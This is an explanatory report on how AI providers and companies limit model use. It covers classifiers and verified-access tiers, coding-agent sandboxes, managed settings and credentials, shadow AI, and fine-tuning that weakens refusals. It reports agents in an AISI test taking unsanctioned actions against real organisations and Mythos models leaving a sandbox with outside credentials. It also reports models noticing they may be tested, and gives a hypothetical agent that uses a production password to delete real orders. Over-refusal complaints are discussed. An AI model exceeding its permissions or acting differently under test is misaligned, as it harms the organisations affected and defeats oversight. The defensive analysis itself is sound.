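OpenAI offers developers a moderation service that scores text for categories such as violence, and its toolkit for building agents includes guardrails. Both are optional, like the guardrail libraries described earlier. OpenAI runs its own safeguards regardless, and it can suspend accounts that break its usage policies. If the retailer stops using the moderation service, it loses a warning that a customer is misusing the assistant, but OpenAI may still notice the misuse and hold the retailer responsible. Only OpenAI can relax its safeguards against cyber misuse. Some can still apply even to customers it has approved for looser restrictions, according to its help page on Daybreak, its suite of cybersecurity products.

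Anthropic runs classifiers on every request to Claude Fable, a family of highly capable models open to all customers. The classifiers on Fable 5 and 5.1 screen for offensive hacking, much of biology, attempts to copy the model by training another on its answers, and some work on building large language models. Developers can choose what happens after a block, but they can't turn the classifiers off.

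The customer's complaint about the cracked table and the rude driver would almost certainly pass all of Anthropic's classifiers, because it doesn't involve anything like a cyberattack. If the retailer used Gemini and turned on the harassment filter, the filter might block her message.

### One request through a provider's classifiers

Suppose one of the retailer's developers asks Fable to carry out a penetration test, an authorised mock attack, on the refund page. Her request goes through these stages:

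1. Classifiers check the request and everything else the model reads, including files, search results and its memory of earlier conversations. A note in an old file can therefore trigger a block even if the request itself is harmless.
2. If the request passes, Fable starts its reply, but a classifier can still stop it partway through.
3. After a block, Anthropic's own apps run the request again on a less capable model from its Opus family and label the answer with that model's name. If the developer has turned this switching off, the conversation pauses and she can reword the request.
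4. Anthropic stores prompts and replies so that it can look for misuse. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, gives the period as 30 days for Fable 5 at its launch.
5. Anthropic can act against the account. According to TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, the company removes users who consistently try to defeat its safeguards.

A penetration test would probably fail at the first stage, and Opus 4.8 would answer instead. Claude's API, however, switches models only if the developer has set that up. Otherwise, a blocked request returns status code 200, which normally means success, and a separate field gives the reason the model stopped. Software that checks only the status code may show a customer a blank or half-finished answer. The Gemini API returns an error, which is harder to overlook.

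Switching models makes a wrong block less harmful, since the developer gets a weaker answer instead of none, but some performance is still lost. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* gives test results for Fable 5.1 with its safeguards on and for Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser ones. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming work, Fable scored 55.8 per cent and Mythos 60.9 per cent. Some of that five-point gap may be chance, but it is a noticeable loss on a test of ordinary technical skill.

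Anthropic also charges for a request blocked before Fable has written anything if the block comes from its classifiers for biology, copying or model building. It says that charging disrupts organised attacks on the safeguards and that, as of September 2026, false positives were rarest in those categories. A researcher whose harmless biology question is blocked still pays for it, but the retailer's developer wouldn't pay for a request blocked as hacking before Fable had written anything.

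### What the check costs the provider

Anthropic has described two generations of constitutional classifiers, which it trains from a written set of rules, or constitution, about what to allow and what to block. An early prototype refused too many harmless requests and needed a lot of extra computing. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that an updated version raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points and added about 23 per cent to the computing needed to run the model.

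*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), also by Anthropic researchers, describes a successor with a refusal rate of 0.05 per cent on real traffic. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the extra computing the successor needs at about 1 per cent.

| | 2025 system | 2026 system |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals per 100,000 requests | 380 | 50 |
| Extra computing | about 23% | about 1% |
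| Added to a $10,000 computing bill | about $2,300 | about $100 |

The saving comes mostly from running the expensive check less often. A probe, which is a very small classifier, screens all traffic by reading the numbers inside the model as it works. When an exchange looks suspicious, the system sends it to a larger classifier. UNU's *From catching bad words to understanding bad intent*, an explainer from the United Nations University, says that this happens to about 5.5 per cent of exchanges. If the probe costs *a*, the larger classifier costs *b*, and *s* is the share of exchanges it receives, the average cost is

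*a* + *sb*.

Suppose the probe adds almost no compute and the larger classifier would add 20 per cent if it ran on all traffic. Running the classifier on only 5.5 per cent of traffic then adds about 0.055 × 20, or 1.1 per cent, in total. A developer who rents the model can copy the two-stage design but not the probe, because only whoever runs the model can read its internal numbers.

The paper's 40-fold cut in computing overhead is relative to a baseline classifier that reads each reply together with the conversation before it, not to the earlier constitutional classifiers, as UNU says. If a 40-fold cut leaves an overhead of about 1 per cent, the baseline must have added roughly 40 per cent, more than the 2025 system did. Between the two published systems, overhead fell about 23-fold, which is still enough to make it a weak objection to using the classifiers.

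Even at 0.05 per cent, most refusals are probably wrong, for the same reason as at the retailer. If 1 request in 100,000 sought serious help with a weapon, at most 10 of the 500 or so refusals in a million requests would be right. But a weapon that kills thousands of people would cause such large losses to others (*E* in the earlier inequality) that preventing even a small chance of it could justify about 490 wrong refusals.

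Fable's classifiers block much more. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says they triggered in less than 5 per cent of sessions on average at the June launch. A session can contain many requests, so this figure can't be directly compared with the 0.05 per cent. Anthropic made the classifiers broad on purpose. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company blocked almost all biology at launch because a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone.

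Anthropic has since narrowed its cyber and biology safeguards. In August it rewrote the biology rules with advice from experts and retrained the classifier, which cut biology blocks by about 85 per cent in its tests. With Fable 5.1, in September, Claude Code users could expect about 60 per cent fewer interventions per session from the cyber safeguards. For Fable 5.2, in November, Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports further cuts of about 60 per cent in cyber blocks and 40 per cent in biology blocks. Together, these cuts would reduce every 100 blocks at launch to about 16 for cyber and 9 for biology, though these totals are rough because the measurements cover different products.

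Part of the September drop in blocks came from a change of policy rather than better judgement, since Anthropic began to let Fable look for software vulnerabilities. The 85 per cent figure is also ambiguous, because Anthropic applied it in August to biology blocks in general and in September to harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. Anthropic says that the safeguards on Fable 5.2 are as robust as those on 5.1. It had commissioned two outside organisations to test the cyber safeguards on 5.1, and it reported no critical failure.

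### The same model with looser safeguards

Some customers need what the classifiers block. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, while organisations have to apply for Mythos, which has looser safeguards for work in cybersecurity or biomedical research. Anthropic was already making such exemptions in 2025. In a report on its safeguards that year, it said it manually vetted users before lifting its classifiers, checking whether the organisation was legitimate, followed Anthropic's policies and protected its own information.

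Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced three levels of access for security work in October 2026. The table draws on Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026).

| Level | Work it adds | Who can get it | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Investigating incidents, analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Security teams, open-source maintainers, individuals with a record of reporting vulnerabilities | A few days |
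| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration tests and simulated attacks | Internal and government test teams, security testing firms | Up to a few weeks, with Defense Access meanwhile for those who qualify |
| Specialized Access | Tests of systems such as power grids and flight controls | A limited group of verified organisations | Case by case, with the US government |

Anthropic tested these access levels on Opus 5.5 with ten multi-stage hacking challenges, each attempted five times. With no special access, the classifiers blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point, and the other 4 succeeded. Under Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34. Defense Access isn't meant for simulated attacks, so the blocks aren't a flaw. But a defender whose investigation turns into an attack test will probably be blocked too, though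 later than a member of the public would be.

Approved customers still face some controls. Red Team Access keeps real-time blocks on actions such as deploying ransomware, and Anthropic's *Real time cyber safeguards* says that the usage policy applies in full at every level. Anthropic also monitors for misuse, which normally requires it to keep data, by default for 30 days according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The French trade publication LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes the arrangement as an exchange in which specialists accept closer monitoring to get Claude without its filters.

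Banks and hospitals may have promised their own clients that no supplier will keep such data. Anthropic plans to address this with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which stores the data in the customer's own cloud and runs automated monitoring there. By default, the customer will also do any human review. This protects privacy, but it means the customer partly reviews itself, so more depends on the automated monitoring. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can keep their existing no-retention terms.

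Anthropic also offers Mythos with restricted output through Claude Security, a product that scans code for vulnerabilities and proposes repairs. According to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access for AI-Assisted Security Audits*, the user receives only certain outputs, such as a vulnerability or a patch, and a person has to approve each fix. Customers on Anthropic's enterprise plan can use Claude Security without joining the verification programme. If the retailer has that plan, its developer could have Mythos examine the refund page's code without the programme's vetting.

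OpenAI says its tiers began in February 2026 with automated identity checks for individuals. The tiers matter more for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI slowed that model's development in August after finding large advances in its coding and cybersecurity abilities, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*. The public gets Astra with standard safeguards. By late November, organisations approved for the higher tier, Daybreak Red, could get fewer refusals from it. Approval for the lower tier, Daybreak Blue, loosened the safeguards on some other models but did not by itself loosen Astra's.

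OpenAI may ask applicants about their organisation and its security skills, the defensive work they plan, and the account they will use, and may ask for evidence that they can be trusted. Individuals can apply only for Blue and have to be adults. Buying a contract doesn't guarantee approval.

After approval, an administrator must still enable the looser safeguards for particular people or projects, and they must also be turned on for the request itself. If the retailer had approval, its penetration tester could use them while the customer-service assistant kept the standard safeguards. For GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model that needs separate approval, OpenAI also restricts the network addresses from which requests may come, so a stolen key would be much less useful.

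### Testing with the classifiers off

Evaluators often need the widest exemptions because they want to know what a model could do if its safeguards failed. If they had left the classifiers on in the test with 50 blocked attempts, they would have learned nothing about the model's hacking ability.

The AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's testing body, had such an exemption in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge across seven models. AISI had switched off the providers' cyber classifiers and deliberately given the agents access to the live internet. In 10 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action directed at real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions and found no evidence of real-world harm.

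Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 2, both in a single run. By subtraction, the problem arose in 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs, or 21 per cent, and in 1 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35, or 3 per cent. These are poor estimates of how either model would behave elsewhere, because many of the actions were connected. AISI had also set up some of the tasks wrongly, so that they appeared to the agent impossible to complete within the rules. But agents also exceeded their limits in some correctly configured runs.

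AISI doesn't report the same runs with the classifiers on, so we can't tell whether they would have prevented the incident. But the other defences were weak. The sandbox protected AISI's internal systems, but AISI had no monitoring designed to watch this test as it ran. The actions began on 25 July, and general security monitoring raised the alarm on 28 July. AISI then stopped the runs within about an hour. It concedes that in several cases the actions failed only because people outside the test were vigilant.

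An exemption from one control therefore needs to be replaced by another control that deals with the same danger. Vetting alone wouldn't have helped, because AISI was already a trusted partner and its staff meant no harm. Vetting makes it less likely that a person will misuse a model, but it doesn't limit what an agent can do. Stored logs only help investigators afterwards. There was no check between the agent and the internet. AISI is now adding finer network controls and live monitoring that can block actions outside a test's scope, and its staff will have to justify internet access each time.

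Newer models may need such limits less often. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, and that an agent could solve most of them only by leaving the sandbox. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39 per cent of scenarios, compared with 3.1 per cent for Mythos 5.2. However, the 5.2 models more often flagged that they might be in a test than other recent Claude models did, which makes their behaviour outside tests harder to predict. A rate of 3.1 per cent is also still too high for an evaluator to leave the network open.

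### What refused users object to

A provider can't see the circumstances behind a request. If the retailer's developer asks for a penetration test, Fable's classifier can't check whether the retailer agreed to it. In biology, legitimate work on a medicine can look like work on a poison. Anthropic points out that scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, from toxic parts of snake venom.

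Anthropic replies that people who want to cause harm know this too, and disguise their work as ordinary research. More explanation in the conversation doesn't settle the matter, because anyone can type it. That is a good reason to check identity and purpose outside the conversation, as the verification programmes do, though it is less reassuring for researchers who don't qualify for one.

Legitimate users have had requests refused. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that the leading models often refused requests from many cyber defenders. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports a backlash from AI researchers when Fable 5 began sending questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity to an older model. Mowshowitz called Fable's safeguards overeager and not especially precise.

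The providers largely concede that their controls hinder legitimate researchers. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges "high friction for some researchers" and offers less restricted access to selected institutions that have service agreements with OpenAI. Anthropic says it expected to frustrate biologists and accepted this because misuse could be catastrophic. Outsiders can't easily check whether this tradeoff is worthwhile. The published figures show how much less often the classifiers fire, but not how many of the people they stop are legitimate or how many attacks they prevent.

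Appeals can be slow. Anthropic aims to answer applications for Defense Access within days, which is reasonable for a planned project but too slow for a company in the middle of a break-in. Biologists waited longer, because Fable 5 launched in June 2026 with nearly all biology blocked, and by early September Anthropic had enrolled only the first participants in its life-sciences programme. Mythos 5.1 was then available only to a set of organisations in the United States. Anthropic provides a feedback button for reporting a single wrong block, and OpenAI asks approved users to send the details to its support staff. Neither company's guide gives a deadline for a reply.

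Exemptions are least useful to developers who build products for other people. OpenAI forbids Daybreak customers from using their access in customer-facing applications or passing it on to third parties. This makes sense because vetting a firm reveals little about its customers. But a start-up that sells a security tool to hospitals could be approved for its own tests and still have to ship a product that refuses the hospitals' requests. OpenAI directs such firms to a separate partner programme, and those it turns away may look for a less restricted model.

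## Limits on coding agents that the developer cannot change

A provider's classifiers run next to the model, but a coding agent's commands run on the developer's own computer. Limits on what those commands can reach have to come from that computer or from the systems it connects to.

Suppose one of the furniture retailer's developers asks an agent to delete everything more than a year old from the test database, a practice version of the shop's records with invented orders. Her computer also holds a password for the production database, which contains the real orders, because she sometimes repairs faults there. The project folder contains a file instructing the agent never to touch production. The agent finds that the test password has expired, looks for another, finds the production one, and uses it to delete most of the shop's real order history.

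### Why a written rule doesn't stop the agent

Coding agents run commands with the same permissions as the person using them, according to NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*. When the agent opens the file with the production password, the operating system checks only whether the developer's account may read it. The production database checks only whether the password is valid, and neither system reads the project file.

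The model receives the project file and usually follows it, but the file works only as advice, like the rules file in OpenClaw. Ge argues that firm enforcement needs permission checks when the agent calls its tools.

An approval prompt, or the classifier that replaced it in Claude Code, can stop a command before it runs. But the command might just start a script that then deletes data. NVIDIA points out that once another program is running, the agent's own software can no longer monitor or control what that program does.

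### Operating-system sandboxes

In a sandbox, the operating system controls what a coding agent can access. Someone lists the folders the agent may read or change and the network addresses it may contact. Each time the agent tries to open a file or a connection, the operating system checks the list and blocks anything it doesn't permit. The same check applies to every program the agent starts, including scripts the agent wrote itself.

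NVIDIA's red team, which looks for weaknesses by attacking systems, considers three controls mandatory:

- Block network connections except to known, approved addresses, so that the agent can't send data to strangers.
- Block changes to files outside the project folder. Some of those files run automatically, for example when the developer opens a terminal.
- Block changes to the agent's configuration files wherever they are, because they can contain commands that run outside the sandbox. The developer may edit these files by hand, but the agent may not, even with her approval.

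NVIDIA recommends six more controls. Companies should block the agent from reading files outside the project folder, and sandbox the whole code editor along with everything it starts. They should run the sandbox in a virtual machine, which has its own operating system kernel. They should also require a new approval each time the agent needs an exception, keep passwords from the agent, and clear out old sandboxes before code and secrets build up in them.

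NVIDIA drew up the list mainly to defend against hostile instructions in the material an agent reads, but the same limits apply when the agent makes a mistake. In the database example, the three mandatory controls would let the agent read the production password, because NVIDIA only recommends blocking reads. They would stop it from using the password unless the production database's address was on the approved list. If the retailer keeps both databases on one server at the same address, approving that address allows access to both, and the deletion goes ahead.

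Strict defaults help only until the work requires an exception. By default, OpenAI's coding agent Codex runs on a developer's computer with no network access and can change files only in the project folder, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. Under those defaults, the agent couldn't reach either database. The developer would have to open a connection to the test database, and her employer's protection would depend on how narrowly she limited that connection.

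OpenAI's network policy for its internal use of Codex permits expected addresses, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones (OpenAI, 2026). Users can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the whole session. NVIDIA considers approvals that carry over to later actions inadequate, and the database example suggests why. If the developer had let the agent connect to production that morning to look up one customer's order, a session-long approval could still have applied when the agent started deleting data.

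The same policy can also protect less on Windows. According to GitHub's *Enterprise managed settings*, the sandbox for GitHub Copilot, another coding assistant, applies its address rules through a proxy, a program that relays network traffic. The sandbox stops other programs from connecting directly on macOS and Linux, but relies on them to use the proxy on Windows.

Codex had a comparable gap on Windows in June 2026, according to OpenAI's *Managed configuration*. An administrator's ban on reading certain files applied to the agent's own file tools but not to programs the agent started from the command line. A script run by the agent might therefore have been able to read the production password file despite a ban.

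In AISI's tests in July 2026, isolation that protected AISI's own systems but left the internet open let agents act against real outside organisations.

### Managed settings

A sandbox limits the developer only if she can't switch it off. Managed settings are meant to prevent her from doing so. An administrator writes a policy and delivers it to each computer as a file, through device-management software, or from the vendor's servers. The agent reads both the policy and the developer's own settings, and follows the policy where they conflict.

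Organizations often use a policy like this to disable bypass mode. In the database example, a person or a classifier would then review the deletion before it ran. That is weak protection on its own, since developers approve almost every prompt. The policy would protect the retailer better if it also required a sandbox and barred the agent from reading the file containing the production password.

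The table compares the managed settings of three coding agents, using documentation from June 2026 for Codex and November 2026 for the others. The details for Claude Code come from Anthropic's *Managed settings*.

| | Claude Code | Codex | GitHub Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| How can an administrator restrict approval modes? | Disable bypass mode, auto mode or both | List the permitted approval policies and sandbox modes | Disable bypass mode, assisted approval or both |
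| Can developers approve more commands in advance? | Yes, unless the administrator accepts only managed rules | Yes, but the administrator's stricter rules win | Not past the administrator's deny and ask rules |
| What happens if the policy doesn't load? | The program refuses to start if the policy file is malformed, but starts without a policy if the file is missing | It continues without the cloud policy if it has no valid saved copy and can't fetch one | It can use a saved copy, unless the administrator requires a fresh one |

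An administrator who relies on the cloud policy for Codex should disconnect a test computer and see what happens, because newer versions may behave differently.

Some locks cover less than their names suggest. GitHub added a lock on Copilot's bypass mode in June 2026 (GitHub, *Enterprise-managed settings now support bypass permission controls*, 2026). According to GitHub's *Enterprise managed settings reference*, in July the lock blocked the main command-line options for approving everything, but not the separate options for approving all tools or all file locations. By November, it blocked those too.

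Making Copilot's sandbox mandatory also takes three settings. The first turns it on and stops developers from disabling it in their own configuration. The second stops them from leaving the sandbox for the rest of the session when a prompt offers to run something outside it, which the first setting still allows. The third stops the agent from working on computers where the sandbox can't run. An administrator who chose only the first might reasonably think the sandbox was already mandatory.

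Administrators can also undo their own policies by accident. When several policies reach one computer, Claude Code by default applies only the highest-ranked one, with exceptions for certain settings. If the retailer disabled bypass mode through a file on every computer, and a colleague later set a default model in Anthropic's web console, Claude Code would ignore most of the file because the console ranks higher. Judging by Anthropic's list of exceptions, the ignored settings would include the lock on bypass mode. Administrators can set Claude Code to merge the policies instead.

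A developer with administrator rights on her own computer can edit the policy. Anthropic suggests that companies use device-management software to reinstall the policy on a schedule, which limits how long a change lasts. The programmer gt-oai (2026) acknowledged a similar weakness in Codex in *Cache cloud requirements*, a note preserved in a third-party copy of Codex's code. Codex adds a digital signature to its saved copy of the policy to deter casual tampering, but a determined user could build a version of Codex without the checks.

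Even on a well-managed computer, each policy governs only the programs that enforce it. Anthropic states that its managed settings apply only to Claude Code, so a developer could still call the model from another tool without them. GitHub (2026) warns customers that any program outside their policy is a gap.

Microsoft's code editor, VS Code, can run Claude and Codex agents as well as Copilot, but those two agents can't enforce Copilot's managed settings. According to Microsoft's *Manage AI settings in enterprise environments*, VS Code therefore disables both by default wherever those settings apply. An administrator can permit them again, but they then run without Copilot's managed limits.

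### Fixed rules for each tool call

A policy check examines each action the agent proposes, then blocks it, asks the developer about it or lets it run. Unlike a classifier, fixed rules always produce the same result for the same action, and an administrator can read all of them to find out what they do.

Copilot's managed rules can cover shell commands, reading files, changing files and contacting network addresses. Once an administrator has written such rules, Copilot applies them in this order:

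1. If a deny rule matches the action, Copilot blocks it.
2. If an ask rule matches, Copilot requests a new approval. Bypass mode doesn't remove this prompt, and an earlier approval doesn't count.
3. If an allow rule matches, the action runs without a prompt.
4. If no rule matches, Copilot asks the developer.

A company may have several sets of rules, perhaps one from head office and one from the team that manages its laptops. Copilot blocks whatever any of them denies, but an allow rule works only if every set with an allow list permits the action. If *A*₁, *A*₂ and so on are the allow lists and *D*₁, *D*₂ and so on are the deny lists, the actions that can run without a prompt under these rules are

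(*A*₁ ∩ *A*₂ ∩ …) − (*D*₁ ∪ *D*₂ ∪ …),

minus any that match an ask rule. If head office allows the project's tests and Python, while the laptop team allows the tests and the package installer, only the tests run without a prompt.

In the database example, the administrator could deny any shell command containing the production server's name. This rule would block a deletion the agent typed directly. But if the agent put the same deletion in a script, the command would contain only the script's name, so Copilot would only ask the developer whether to run it. She would have to open the script to see which database it used.

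Rules work better when the agent has to use a dedicated database tool. Each request to the tool could name the database and the operation, and a rule could permit deletion only where the database is "test". *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about three customers, reports that Gusto sends its agents' requests to many outside tools through a proxy that checks them. If a company runs such a proxy on its own server, a developer can't use administrator rights on a laptop to change the rules. But the agent must have no other route to the database, and a production password on the laptop would give it one.

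A rule also has to identify a tool reliably. Copilot can recognise a tool server by its name, its address or the command that starts it. Users choose the names, so GitHub recommends using the address or command when the server's identity matters.

Companies that need more complicated rules can have Copilot or Codex run a custom script before an action. In Copilot, if the administrator's script takes too long, the action goes ahead unchecked. A script that looks up the database in a slow company directory could therefore let actions through when the directory is busy. Microsoft advises administrators to test timeouts separately from other failures.

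Fixed rules catch only the problems someone anticipated. The judge model in Ge's research design might detect that a command deletes from the production database when the developer asked for a clean-up of the test database, even if no rule covers that case.

The judge is much slower than the rest of Ge's design. In a trial of 100 cases with all four layers running, the median delay was about 980 milliseconds, of which the sandbox, permission tokens and log together added about 18. Over twenty checked actions, the delay would total about 20 seconds with the judge and less than half a second without it.

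Ge also tested two judges in sequence, a small local model followed by a commercial one. Together they stopped about 92 per cent of malicious actions and wrongly blocked 1.9 to 6.7 per cent of harmless ones. The best single local judge stopped more attacks but also blocked more harmless actions. These tests used artificial attacks, so they give little idea of how often a judge would catch an agent that had simply picked up the wrong password.

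### Credentials that can't do much damage

The retailer could instead give the agent its own database account, with rights only in the test database. Each database checks whether an account may perform the operation it requests, so the production database would reject the agent's requests whether they came through a shell command, a script or a dedicated tool, and whether or not the developer had turned on bypass mode. Because the check runs at the database, it is on every path to the orders, as the definition of a non-bypassable control requires.

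The agent must have access only to its own account. If the developer's production password is still in a file the agent can read, the agent can use that instead, as it did in the example. The retailer would need to take the password off the laptop or stop the agent from reading it. Giving the agent its own account also wouldn't help if that account could access both databases.

Hiding a password from an agent doesn't limit what the agent can do with it. NVIDIA recommends secret injection, in which something outside the agent supplies a password when a program needs it, so the agent never receives it. This stops the agent from copying the password into a log or posting it online. But if a proxy adds the production password to every database request, the agent can still delete real orders. An agent given the password to a test account with narrow permissions might leak it, but whoever found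 it could damage only invented orders.

OpenAI's cloud version of Codex keeps secrets from the agent by splitting each job into two stages. During setup, the system can use the secrets and the network to install what the project needs. It then deletes the secrets before the agent starts, and the agent works offline unless the developer has enabled internet access. This suits a job such as fixing the refund page, where the agent mostly needs code, but not tidying a database, where it needs a working password throughout.

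The products offer smaller protections on developers' own computers. An administrator can stop Copilot from automatically passing a GitHub access token to commands in the sandbox, and can block those commands from the macOS Keychain, which stores passwords. OpenAI's staff keep the logins for Codex and its connected tools in the operating system's password store. This is safer than keeping them in a plain text file, but a program that uses a login can still do everything the login permits.

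The short-lived permissions in Ge's design would further limit what the account can do. For the clean-up, the agent might receive a token that lets it delete data from the test database for ten minutes. It could still delete the wrong test orders, but it would not delete real ones.

If the retailer had time for only one change, it should probably create the narrow database account and remove the production password from the laptop. The other three mechanisms depend on somebody correctly listing addresses, commands or settings in advance. They are still worth adding, because that account doesn't stop the agent from deleting the developer's files or sending the retailer's code to a stranger.

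### What the limits cost

Much of the effort goes into maintaining the lists. Evan Magnussen, platform engineering manager at the healthcare technology company Garner Health, told Vorwerck that before auto mode he had to compile lists of approved commands by hand, then watch Claude Code reject commands that developers had chained together. An administrator can reduce this work by approving more commands, but approving too many leaves a gap that may go unnoticed.

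Sandboxes can also break ordinary programming work. Copilot's sandbox can block access to development tools' settings and stored files, because these may contain passwords. GitHub warns that package installation and builds may then fail until someone allows access to the folders they need. On Windows, one combination of Copilot's network settings prevents sandboxed commands from starting.

A rule written for one product can interfere with another. Anthropic's Cowork, a desktop tool that runs on Claude Code, uses its own allow rules to get permission to change the folders a user chooses. If the administrator accepts only managed allow rules, Cowork loses that permission. In sessions that require approval for edits, it can't display the approval prompt, so it reports each attempt to save a file as blocked. The administrator has to add the folders to the company's policy before the work can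 continue.

Failing closed also has drawbacks. One misplaced comma in a Claude Code policy file stops the program from starting on every computer that receives the file. If a company requires Copilot to fetch a fresh policy at each start, a developer who is offline can't use it normally. Developers who prefer Claude or Codex in VS Code lose that option when their company introduces managed settings for Copilot, even if those settings have nothing to do with permissions.

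No good published figures exist for how much work fixed limits block. The closest in these accounts is from Gusto, where about 10 per cent of one team's session transcripts since mid-May 2026 included at least one block by the auto mode classifier. Gusto's staff considered the blocks well judged. Because the figure covers only a classifier, it is weak evidence of how often a sandbox or a deny rule would block work.

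Many employees at a company may use the same approval mode even if the company hasn't locked it. In February 2026, Garner Health gave Claude Code to all 550 employees, with connections to its sales, customer-support and data systems. Magnussen and most of his colleagues now use auto mode in every session. Vorwerck doesn't report that Garner made the mode compulsory, or that all 550 employees use it.

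Magnussen says auto mode has needed little adjustment, although he set his to block the agent from sending messages or emails without approval. Teams working on the company's core intellectual property have made the classifier stricter or looser. He attributes his confidence to standard workflows and records of what the agents do, and says it would be very dangerous to let everyone build their own workflows without those records. Anthropic chose the customers and published the article, so Garner's experience is better evidence that a company can work this way than it is that most companies would be satisfied doing so.

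## What platform enforcement cannot reach: other models, fine-tuning and open weights

A control on one platform or computer has no effect on work a developer does elsewhere. If one of the furniture retailer's developers finds the company's guardrail too strict, she can use another provider's model from a personal account. She can also fine-tune the model, which may weaken the refusals its provider trained into it, or download a different model and run it herself. Developers often do these things for other reasons, such as price or accuracy, and lose some of the controls without meaning to.

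### Another provider or a personal account

Suppose the retailer enforces a Bedrock guardrail on every account in its organisation. A marketing employee signs in to a chatbot with her own email address, pastes in fifty customer complaints and asks for a summary. Her request doesn't pass through Bedrock or the company's gateway, so neither can screen or record it.

Security staff call this shadow AI, and surveys suggest it is common. In December 2025 and January 2026, Lenovo surveyed 6,000 full-time employees in twelve countries, at organisations with at least 1,000 workers. More than 70 per cent used AI tools every week, according to HCAMag's *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls*. Help Net Security's *Shadow AI risks deepen as 31% of users get no employer training* puts the share who used AI outside the IT department's control at between one-fifth and one-third.

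Other surveys give higher figures. IT Brief New Zealand's *Shadow AI use surges as staff trade security for speed* (2026) reports that 86 per cent of the 2,000 UK and US employees surveyed by the cybersecurity company BlackFog used AI tools for work at least weekly. BlackFog found that 49 per cent used tools their employer had not approved. Journal of Accountancy's *Lurking in the shadows* describes a survey by the security news site Cybernews in which the share was even higher. The market research firm IDC (2025) asked people which kinds of tool they used.

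| Survey | Sample | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Lenovo | 6,000 employees of large organisations in 12 countries | 20–33% used AI outside the IT department's control |
| BlackFog | 2,000 employees in the UK and US | 49% used tools their employer had not sanctioned |
| Cybernews | More than 1,000 employees in the US | 59% used unapproved tools; 93% of executives and senior managers did |
| IDC | Employees in Europe, the Middle East and Africa | 39% used free tools at work; 17% used tools they paid for themselves |

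The differences are too large to be due to chance. If BlackFog had drawn its 2,000 people at random, its 49 per cent would be accurate to within about 2 percentage points. The surveys probably reached different people and asked different questions. For example, an employer may well allow a free tool, so IDC's 39 per cent isn't a count of rule-breakers. Lenovo and BlackFog also sell technology to employers, who may buy more of it if they worry about shadow AI.

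All four surveys count people, so someone who asks a chatbot to shorten one email a week counts as much as someone who uploads customer data every day. The surveys also cover employees in general, whereas the form of bypass that matters most here is developers building applications on models their company hasn't approved. No comparable figures exist for those developers.

TechIntelPro's *Shadow AI Risks Rise* (2026) reports that 63 per cent of respondents to BlackFog's survey thought it acceptable to use AI without IT oversight if the company offered no approved option, and 60 per cent would accept security risks to work faster or meet deadlines. Journal of Accountancy reports that approved tools commonly fall short of what employees need. A company can probably reduce shadow AI by offering a better tool, though a very strict guardrail might make the approved tool worse. The figure for executives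 is a problem for any plan that relies on discipline, because executives would have to enforce the rule.

The marketing employee still gets whatever safeguards the chatbot's provider applies to everyone. The retailer also keeps the controls on its own systems. A chatbot on a personal account has no password for the payment system, so it can't issue refunds. If the retailer stops marketing staff from exporting complaints in bulk, she has much less to paste. The retailer could also block the chatbot's address on her work laptop, but not on her phone.

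### Fine-tuning can weaken refusals by accident

Suppose the retailer wants its assistant to sound more like its staff. It collects 15,000 old customer emails with the replies staff sent, and fine-tunes the model on them. Training adjusts the weights so that the model becomes more likely to produce those replies. If *x*ᵢ is an email, *y*ᵢ the reply to it, *θ* the original weights and *Δ* the change to them, training looks for the *Δ* that minimises

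−Σ log *p*(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ; *θ* + *Δ*).

This formula doesn't measure whether the model still refuses harmful requests. If the emails contain no such requests, the model can stop refusing some of them while its score on the emails keeps improving.

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, showed that fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the training data isn't deliberately harmful. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca, a general-purpose collection of instructions and answers, and tested it with 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 uses that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibited. GPT-4 graded the answers for harmfulness from 1 to 5, and 31.8 per cent received a 5, the worst grade. Deliberately harmful training data weakened refusals much further.

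Adding 250 examples of refusals to the training data reduced the number of worst-grade answers from 105 to 72. Adding 1,000 did no better, with 73, and the model remained less safe than it had been before fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues also found that larger adjustments at each training step and smaller batches of examples generally did more damage to safety. A developer who changes these training settings to improve the assistant's tone could weaken its refusals further.

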